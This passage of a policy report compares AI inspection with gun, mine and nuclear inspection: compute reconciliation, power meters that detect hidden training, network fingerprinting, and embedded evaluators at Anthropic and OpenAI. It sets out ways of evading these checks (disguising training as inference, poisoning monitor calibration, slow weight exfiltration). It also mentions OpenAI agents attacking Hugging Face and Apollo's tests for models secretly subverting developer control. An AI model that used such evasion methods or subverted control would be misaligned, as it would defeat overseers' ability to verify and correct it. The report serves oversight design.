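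An AI inspectorate could combine these approaches. Developers would keep their own logs, inspectors would read them on the company's systems, and the agency would copy only what it needed as evidence. The disadvantage is that inspectors would depend on the company's machines and search tools. The agency should avoid collecting model weights, since an office with copies of every developer's best model would be a very attractive target for thieves. The law would also have to settle who keeps the logs when a developer closes or another company buys it, as the gun rules do for dealers.

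### Reconciling compute

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) applies the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, to AI. Countries send the IAEA itemized lists of the nuclear material at each facility. The agency takes the opening stock, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and compares the result with the material on site. Krawec suggests a similar inventory for data centers, covering chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, which the company would submit in confidence. She considers this unlikely in the near future because no international body could demand it. A national legislature, however, could require the inventory within its own country.

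An inventory reveals what a data center could do. To check what it did, inspectors can estimate how much computing the chips performed and compare that with the jobs the developer has declared:

compute performed = number of chips × peak speed × rate of use × time

The rate of use is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on average. It is usually well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take a data center with 100,000 accelerators that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

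100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the declared jobs add up to 95% of this, the missing 5% is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train an undeclared model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

But inspectors would rarely know the rate of use so precisely. In the table, the declared jobs stay fixed at 2.95 × 10^26 FLOP and only the rate changes.

| Actual rate of use | Compute performed | Difference from declared jobs |
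|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.80 × 10^26 | −1.6 × 10^25 |
| 38% | 2.95 × 10^26 | None |
| 40% | 3.11 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 42% | 3.27 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^25 |

Inspectors who assume 40% when the true rate is 38% will accuse an honest company of hiding a large training run, and they will miss a hidden run if they accept the company's figure of 38% when the true rate is 40%. Each percentage point equals about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so to detect a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP they must know the average rate to within about 1.3 points. In 2024, Meta reported rates between 38% and 43% at different stages of training the largest version of Llama 3. Many chips can also do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the peak speed also depends on the job.

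Inspectors could avoid much of this uncertainty by counting chip-hours first. The data center in the example has 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours. The software that assigns jobs to machines can record whether each chip was working, idle or out of service during each hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of the total. If the log accounts for only 95% of the chip-hours, inspectors can ask about particular machines on particular nights without estimating how fast they ran. Most of the gaps would probably have ordinary explanations, as they do at gun dealers. Jobs crash, machines wait for repair, and people run tests without labeling them.

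Inspectors would not need to examine every job. Suppose they pick 100 chip-hours at random and ask the developer to show what each chip was doing. If a hidden run used 3.2% of all chip-hours, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 100 falls within it (1 − 0.968^100). Picking 100 jobs from a list would work much worse, because the hidden run might be one entry among thousands. Financial auditors often sample by dollars instead of by invoices for the same reason.

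The inspectors would still have to recognize the hidden run. A developer could record it as routine work for customers, so that the records explained every chip-hour. The gun trade has a similar problem with straw purchases, in which someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone else. The buyer lies on the form, but the form is complete and the dealer's book balances.

Inspectors could compare a developer's declared jobs with its compute provider's bills, though the bills alone would not prove what a job was for. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep high-level records of their customers' usage, most of which they already collect for billing and similar purposes. Providers are not always neutral, since some have close partnerships with the developers they serve. If a developer owns its data centers, there are no such bills to compare, so inspectors would rely more on technical checks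 of the machines.

A developer could also divide a run among several sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread evenly over five data centers like the one in the example would use only 0.6% of each one's chip-hours. Inspectors who reconciled each site separately might dismiss gaps that small, so they would need to add up the figures for all the sites a developer uses, including rented ones.

### Which AI records the law requires

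Current law covers some of the records an inspector would want, mostly in summary form. The table compares how the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to the largest developers.

| AI record | Closest older equivalent | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Gun dealer's book | Not required | Not required |
| Job logs | Daily magazine summary | Only a model's total training compute and training time | Not required |
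| Test results | Mine examination book | Required for models with systemic risk | Published summaries |
| Incident reports | Mine accident report | Required for serious incidents | Required for critical safety incidents |
| List of internal problems | Reactor's corrective action records | Not required | Not required |
| Log of access to weights | No close equivalent | Not named, but security must be adequate | Not named, but developers must publish how they protect weights |

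Neither law requires the records that inspectors would need to reconcile compute. The EU's figure for training compute covers a single model and excludes failed runs, experiments and other work on the same chips, so inspectors would learn little by subtracting it from a data center's capacity. The EU's documentation rules also apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

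The United States briefly had broader federal requirements. A 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs. Under the order's plan for compute providers, described by Heim and colleagues, providers would identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Gun dealers have 24 hours to answer a question about a particular gun, but neither California nor the EU has set a similar fixed deadline for AI developers. If an AI agent broke into someone's network, such a deadline would let investigators find out which version of the model was running, on whose account and with what permissions, while the answer could still help them stop the attack. They would also learn whether the developer's logs were good enough to answer those questions.

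### Copies leave no gap

Reconciliation works for guns because each one has a serial number and can be in only one place. If someone steals a gun, the dealer's book still has an open entry for it, but the gun is missing. Computing time has no serial numbers, but a chip-hour used for a secret job can't be used for anything else. Model weights have no serial numbers either, and a thief can copy them while leaving the originals in place, so checking the developer's files against a list would not reveal the theft.

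The other half of the dealer inspection, looking for guns that are not in the book, still has some use. A developer could keep a register of every authorized copy of its weights and the machine that holds it, and inspectors could look for copies that are not in the register. But they can search only the machines they know about and can reach, and a stolen copy is likely to be somewhere else.

Even recognizing a copy of a model takes some care. A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of a file of weights, like the fingerprints that protect logs, and use it as a serial number. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. If a thief compressed the model or trained it slightly further, the new file would match nothing in the register, although the model would behave almost the same. Inspectors would have to compare the weights themselves or the models' answers.

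That leaves the records of who opened the files and what data left the building. Copying out a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, and a company that monitors its network should notice a transfer that size. A thief could instead send 22 gigabytes a day for 90 days, which would be much harder to notice at a company that serves millions of customers. Someone with enough access to copy the weights might also be able to alter these records, so they especially need protection from later changes.

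If police found a stolen model on a criminal's computer, they could probably establish which developer had made it, but they would have more trouble finding out how it got there. A gun's serial number leads to a particular shop and sale, whereas exact copies of a model are identical. A developer could make slight, harmless changes to the weights in each authorized copy, so that a stolen one could be matched to the machine it came from. But a thief who retrained the model might erase those changes.

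## Equipment and physical checks

Records can be wrong, so inspectors also examine the equipment. In a mine, a nuclear plant or an explosives store, they can see or measure most hazards on the spot. An inspector in a data center could count the chips and measure their electricity use, but would need much more than that to find out which model the chips were training.

### What inspectors see and measure today

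An NRC inspector checks a safety system partly by following it through the plant with a drawing, such as one of the pumps and pipes that would cool the reactor in an emergency, and checking the positions of valves and switches. A working pump can't deliver water if someone has left its valve shut. This happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, when closed valves kept emergency water from the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident.

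Emergency pumps stand idle most of the time, so plant staff test them at regular intervals. They start a pump and measure its flow, pressure and vibration, or time how long a valve takes to open. NRC inspectors watch some of these tests, without operating the equipment themselves, and compare the readings with the limits the plant must meet.

MSHA inspectors take more of their own measurements. Methane can explode when it makes up about 5% to 15% of the air, and inspectors test for it with a handheld detector. At 1%, the mine must switch off electrical equipment in the affected working area, and at 1.5% it must withdraw everyone who isn't needed to deal with the gas. To measure airflow, an inspector multiplies the speed of the air by the tunnel's cross-sectional area. Air moving at 100 feet per minute through an opening 20 feet wide and 6 feet high delivers 12,000 cubic feet per minute, which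 is above the usual minimum of 9,000 for the last open passage before the coal face. Coal dust takes longer to check because a laboratory has to confirm that at least 80% of the dust in a sample cannot burn.

A regular inspection covers the whole mine, including remote airways where nobody normally works, so inspecting a large mine can take weeks. A representative of the miners may come along without losing pay. Someone who works in a section every day can point out a hazard that the inspector might miss, or mention that the air was much worse yesterday.

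ATF investigators check how a company has built and locked its explosives magazines. The strongest permanent type must resist bullets, fire, weather and theft. If the door has padlocks, it needs two, each under a steel hood that makes it hard to cut. Investigators also check the distance to the nearest occupied building. A magazine holding 1,000 pounds of high explosives must be at least 800 feet away, or 400 feet if a barrier such as an earth bank stands between them.

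### What a data center visit could establish

Parts of a data center suit this kind of inspection well. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) drew up an early list of checks in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Inspectors would compare the chips' identification numbers with the owner's inventory, confirm that the chips were approved models, add up their computing power, and look for signs of tampering.

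A data center with 100,000 accelerators in servers of eight has 12,500 servers, and checking them all at one minute each would take an inspector more than 200 hours. A random sample of 300 servers would have a 95% chance of including at least one that differed from the inventory if 1% of all the servers did. Inspectors could then put numbered seals on the racks, as international nuclear inspectors do with containers of nuclear material, and check on the next visit whether any were broken.

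Inspectors can also check the declared chip count against the building's electricity supply and cooling system. Nearly all the power that chips draw turns into heat, so a building with far more cooling than its declared chips need may contain other machines or have room for a planned expansion.

Inspectors can learn from the network layout what the chips could do together. In large-scale training, groups of chips process different batches of data and must constantly share the resulting adjustments to the model's weights. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, doesn't need such close links between groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore suggests that limiting the connections between chips could make a site unsuitable for training. It warns that better methods of training across weakly connected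 machines may make these limits ineffective.

All these checks concern what the data center is capable of. In a site with fast connections throughout, the racks and cables would look the same whether it was training a new frontier model, improving an old one or serving customers. Even with an accurate figure for total compute, inspectors could not tell whether that compute went into a weather model or one that is good at breaking into networks. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity, and they list doctored logs among the ways to cheat.

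### What a power meter can reveal

Inspectors can attach a power meter outside the machines, where the developer's software can't alter the readings. They might use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did, or what kind.

The first estimate starts from a simple relationship:

energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The overhead covers things like cooling and idle chips. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and where the chip keeps the data, all of which the developer controls, so a small amount of energy-intensive computing can use the same amount of energy as a large amount of efficient computing.

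Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much a dishonest developer could hide in this way. The developer runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the energy it saves on secret work. Leaving out the overhead, the most it can hide, as a share of the machines' capacity, is:

declared share of capacity × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

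Suppose the declared work takes up half the capacity and could plausibly use 1 to 1.5 units of energy per operation, while a hidden operation uses 0.5 units. The developer can then hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or half the capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the remaining time, and in this example it just does.

From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that secret work could reach 116% of capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because the secret work may use a faster number format. This worst case combines the assumptions most favorable to a cheat, but a schedule that used the same energy as honest work still hid at least 41%. Under the tightest restrictions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work under known conditions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

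The 100,000 accelerators in the earlier reconciliation example could perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at full speed. If the 5.9% limit applied to them, a developer could still hide 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the European threshold.

Power readings are better at revealing the kind of work a chip is doing. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the model's weights, which it never does during inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

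Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, their detector caught at least 99% of the training, even though it had learned only from the other disguises. The fourth mixed inference with a light form of training that changes few weights, and the detector caught between 48% and 88% of it, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

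Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, recording what permitted work looks like and flagging everything else. On one chip, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the method depends on honest calibration. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work that set the alarm level, the monitor missed every episode of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the calibration. The tests also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights.

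A sensor on every chip would be expensive, so inspectors might prefer one meter for the whole building. In large training runs, thousands of chips all compute and then all exchange results, about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms 1% of the time. A developer could escape most five-minute checks by varying the amount of work in each cycle enough, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

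Nobody has yet tested this detector on a real data center. It also responds to any load with a regular cycle, so other kinds of computing can trigger it. Even a meter that correctly detects training can't identify the model or its purpose.

### Re-running a sample of the work

To learn which model the chips were training, inspectors need the developer to declare it and some way to check the declaration. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this into two tasks: confirming that the declared work happened as described, and confirming that nothing else ran. Re-running a sample addresses the first. It could work as follows:

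1. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints, along with the code and the order in which the model received its data. It sends the inspectors digital fingerprints of all these files.
2. The inspectors later choose a few short stretches of the run at random.
3. The developer loads the starting checkpoint, code and data for each stretch onto a computer that the inspectors trust. The fingerprints show whether these are the original files.
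4. The computer repeats the training steps, and the inspectors compare the resulting weights with the ones the developer recorded.

If the weights match, the inspectors know what code and data produced that part of the model. They can also test the checkpoint for dangerous abilities, knowing that it belongs to the declared run.

Inspectors who check a training run by repeating parts of it have to keep those parts short. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest training runs with different random starting points produce different but equally valid weights, so repeating a whole run from a new starting point would prove nothing. Repeating a few steps from a fixed checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, should give almost the same result each time. Shorter parts also take less computing time to repeat. If a trusted computer has 500 chips and the developer used 50,000, repeating one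 minute of the work would take at least 100 minutes.

Repeating a computation can give a slightly different result because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Inspectors can allow for small differences, but a dishonest developer might hide changes within that allowance.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that an allowance for rounding differences is largely unnecessary when checking inference. With a few exceptions, an inspector can predict the rounding from the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handled at once. Cankaya built a program that exactly reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a complete pass through a small language model. An inspector could therefore check some declared inference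 without owning the same chips.

Methods for checking training are further behind. Researchers have developed ways to audit fine-tuning, the comparatively short further training of an existing model. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses sealed records to help choose which parts to repeat, while *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) repeats recorded blocks inside a protected part of a computer and accepts small rounding differences. A frontier training run involves far more chips and data than fine-tuning. A developer could instead supply a mathematical proof that it did the computation correctly, which would keep the data private, but *OVIG* (2026) reports that such proofs still require a lot of computation and are hard to use for large models.

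Even a perfect match would not rule out a second, undeclared run on other chips, so inspectors would have to reconcile the declared jobs with the data center's total compute. Baker and colleagues also want better tests to detect code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial re-run while doing something else.

### Recording the network traffic

Chips in different servers can't train a model together without exchanging data, and the finished weights usually have to leave the building to be used elsewhere. Inspectors could therefore monitor the cables. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which network equipment would record fingerprints of all the traffic, and a separate data center would later check whether the computations that produced it had followed the rules.

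Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world:

1. The device changes the timing of each message and certain technical fields that could carry a hidden signal.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the message's contents and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectors. The developer keeps the original.
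3. The inspectors pick fingerprints at random, and the developer sends the matching messages to a secure facility.
4. Computers there confirm that the messages match the fingerprints, then repeat the computations that supposedly produced them.

As with chip-hours, the inspectors could check a random sample. If the developer had misreported one message in 1,000, checking 3,200 messages would give the inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported message.

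The inventors have not built the device, but they think a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration model in a few months. They assume other methods will be available for repeating the computations, and that someone will ensure data has no other way out of the building. An inspector might trace the cables from the machines to the outer wall, much as an NRC inspector follows pipes. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying out a drive.

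The device is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the building unnoticed, but it would not directly prevent the run. To catch the run, inspectors would need to monitor the much heavier traffic between the chips, and Baker and colleagues say nobody has worked out how to use that traffic to verify that only the declared job ran.

### Chips that sign their own records

The activity logs that Wasil and colleagues propose would be more reliable if the chips produced them in a form the developer could not rewrite. The manufacturer would give each chip a secret digital key. When a job started, the chip would calculate a fingerprint of the software it had loaded and sign the record with its key. An inspector could then check which chip had made the record and whether anyone had changed it. If the chip also recorded fingerprints of the model's weights from time to time,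 inspectors could match a checkpoint to the machines that had produced it.

Some of this technology exists. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips offer confidential computing, which runs a job in a protected area and lets an outsider verify what software started there. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied made this feature available through its customer interfaces.

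Chips that keep a trustworthy count of their own operations are much further from being ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware methods for regulating AI and placed this one among those that still need research. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but the manufacturer meant them for finding faults, and they would not be very secure against someone determined to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Harack and colleagues think separate monitoring devices could be ready sooner, perhaps within months, because they wouldn't require a new chip.

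In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected that their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wasil and colleagues cite them as a precedent for chips that report forbidden uses, but the precedent is not encouraging, because by 2022 miners had software that got around the restriction.

Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. Inspectors would then have to visit to look for those traces. They would also need to see the code and data, since they can't tell what a program is for from its valid signature.

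### Export officials' site checks

US export officials already visit companies to check on advanced equipment. In an end-use check, an official from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security visits a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to confirm that the buyer is genuine and that the goods are where they should be. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar State Department program for arms sales, called Blue Lantern.

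These checks mainly guard against someone moving or reselling the goods. An official can read the serial numbers on a rack of chips and confirm that none are missing. But a customer in another country can misuse a chip without moving it, by running a job on it over the internet.

The validated end-user program for data centers comes closer to an AI inspection. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a data center abroad can apply for advance approval to receive American chips, so suppliers don't need a separate license for each shipment. According to WTTL's *Data Center Validated End User Program*, officials consider whether the applicant has agreed to on-site reviews by US government representatives. The Bureau also lists extensive physical and digital security, new reports on the data center's operations, and possibly assurances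 from the host country's government.

The bargain resembles a nuclear license in that a company accepts inspection in return for something it badly wants. It also gives American officials access to buildings in countries where they have no legal right of entry. But once inside, they would have the usual difficulty finding out what the chips had computed.

The 2024 data center program has outlasted the more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. That rule would have used validated end-user programs to govern exports of AI chips to most countries, but AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* now lists it as defunct. The application requirements for the 2024 program were still in the regulations in June 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. The presence of these requirements does not establish how many data centers have been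 approved or whether officials have carried out any reviews.

American data centers don't import their chips under this program, so a domestic version would have to offer them something else, or Congress would have to make inspection compulsory.

### Inspectors as a security risk

A thief could bribe, threaten or hack anyone with access to a developer's weights. Inspectors would be especially attractive targets because they visit several developers. They might also see chip designs or training methods that competitors would pay a great deal for. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. The information that would prove a party is following the rules may also make it less secure.

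Instruments can leak secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which people used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure, its weights, or even text that users had typed, so a power sensor precise enough to recognize training might also help a spy. Inspectors could reduce the risk by using the crudest instrument that works. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector did almost as well with about 39,000 readings a second as with 10 million, and the proposed meter for a whole building needs only two a second.

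To prevent inspectors from stealing a model, the company could have them read the logs and run their tests on its own machines and take away only the results. If the company limited those results to one megabyte a day, a dishonest inspector would need more than 5,000 years to smuggle out a two-terabyte model. The inspectors would have to trust that the machines were running the right test on the right model, though fingerprints of the weights would help them check the model.

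Limits on data protect model weights much better than they protect ideas. An inspector could memorize an important training method in an afternoon and describe it to a competitor years later. Agencies could let only a few inspectors see such methods and bar those inspectors from working for rival developers for some time after they leave.

The other remedy is to use equipment that neither side controls alone. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides would help build and secure. The developer would send encrypted data, the inspectors would supply their tests, and the center's computers would report whether the developer had complied, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The proposal is for rival countries, but a national inspectorate could use a smaller version. The network device designed by Cankaya and colleagues follows a similar principle. It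 splits the light in the optical cable to the inspectors, so the developer can see everything they receive and confirm that it contains only fingerprints.

Nobody has built such a neutral data center for AI, and it would be a new target because secrets from several developers would pass through it. Erasing each developer's data after every check would make it safer. Interest in the problem is growing. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights.

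AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues against waiting for this technology. It proposes that the United States and China let each other's inspectors into their AI companies, with access to code, messages and computing records. It accepts that this would expose trade secrets, but argues that inspection would make little difference because both governments can probably steal those secrets already. The argument is plausible for two powerful governments but weaker for criminals and rival companies, who have fewer ways to steal a model and could gain another by bribing an inspector.

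## Permanent presence on site: resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

Permanent on-site inspectors, such as the NRC's resident inspectors, can see how a business works between inspections. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun admitting outside evaluators to work inside their companies. These evaluators do some of the same work as the NRC's inspectors, but they are there by invitation.

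### The NRC's resident inspectors

In June 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a trial of assigning inspectors to nuclear plants. The trial ended in October 1976, and the NRC adopted the idea in 1977. The agency assigned 20 inspectors in 1978, sped up the program's expansion after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and had residents at every operating site by 1981 (Lochbaum, *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, 2014). The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in December 2022, including some at fuel facilities and construction sites.

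A resident might start the day in the control room, reading the operators' log, then watch the crew adjust the reactor, walk through part of the plant to check its condition, and observe a test or a repair. Residents also read the plant's reports of its own problems and ask workers whether anything worries them. They do some inspections at night and on weekends. When something goes wrong, they give the NRC its first assessment. The agency publishes their findings every quarter, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

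The plant has to give the residents a rent-free office for their use alone. Under the rule, reproduced on FindLaw, the office must be convenient to the plant and private enough that nobody outside can see or hear what goes on in it. Privacy matters because residents take complaints from employees, who may not want their managers to find out. The suggested size for a site with one reactor is 250 square feet. The owner supplies heating, lighting and cleaning, and the NRC supplies furniture and communication equipment. Residents can go wherever regular employees can.

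Some residents come from the Navy's nuclear program or the nuclear industry, and others come straight from college. They train at plants and at an NRC center in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and must pass an examination before a board of at least three people. Every three years they take a refresher course on their plant's type of reactor. To attract people to the job, which can mean moving across the country, the NRC offers a special pay scale and bonuses for relocating and for staying.

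Residents still need support from specialists. When the NRC's inspector general surveyed them for a 2014 audit, only 52% felt that they got prompt, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions. Lochbaum, who briefly taught at the training center, remembered that the agency had put a new colleague with 30 years' experience of one type of reactor in a course on the other type.

An inspector who works at a plant every day may come to see things as its managers do, so the NRC restricts resident inspectors' ties to the plant. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years. They must tell the agency about existing relationships with employees or contractors, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant staff. The NRC's ethics regulations also bar its inspectors, their spouses and their minor children from owning stock in companies that run reactors.

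The NRC's recent cuts also affect the residents, who carry out much of the inspection program. After the cuts, baseline inspections at a typical plant will take about 1,250 hours a year, well under one person's working year, and each plant has at least two residents. That figure excludes other duties, such as responding to accidents and hearing complaints, but an agency under pressure to save money may well question whether it still needs two residents at each plant.

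### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for something similar in AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026). He argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The first of his plan's three steps was for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.

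Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged the same for his company.

Amodei cited the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Federal agencies assign teams of examiners to the largest American banks year-round. Unlike Anthropic's evaluators, these examiners work for the government, have a legal right to see the bank's records, and can't be sent away by the bank.

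On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which could mean much less than giving them the access employees have. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

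Some people objected to that approach before the accord. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

By November, Amodei also wanted federal legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for it, alongside requirements for risk assessment and auditing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

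### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their workspace and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

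METR had less freedom before the new arrangement. On October 20 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had agreed to write before that arrangement. The review relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to block the review altogether but did not use it, and it removed nothing. If Anthropic had blocked an earlier review, however, readers of the published ones would not have known.

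A much bigger study followed on November 5. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29, so most of it came before the October announcement. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. At 40 hours a week per person, the study took roughly 1,100 hours, about what the NRC will spend in a year on baseline inspections of a typical plant after its cuts.

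METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup.

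The team also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have reached either conclusion from the public report alone. Both were also somewhat awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

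Readers could not check much of this. METR was free to give its overall conclusions, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

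A reader therefore has to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence. This takes a lot of trust, because METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about some points. Another evaluator with the same data might have reached a noticeably different estimate.

Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The company was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

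### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Each is to study a particular question for a limited time, with access to what OpenAI thinks the question requires.

Apollo Research has the largest task of those with published details. Its team of six will spend the four months of the pilot looking for signs of subversion, which means a model secretly working against its developer's control. They will test four claims:

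1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

If all six work full time, they will spend around 4,000 hours on this, twice what the NRC used to spend each year on direct inspection of a typical plant. So while the work lasts, the hours compare well with nuclear inspection.

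Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It may also describe the conditions of its work, a right it considers essential.

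Another term, which could matter more, bars Apollo from publishing anything it learns in conversation with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects the company from gossip and employees' misunderstandings. But if an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor for a week and left no record, Apollo might be able to publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement. An NRC resident inspector who heard a similar complaint could go and look, and the agency could demand the records.

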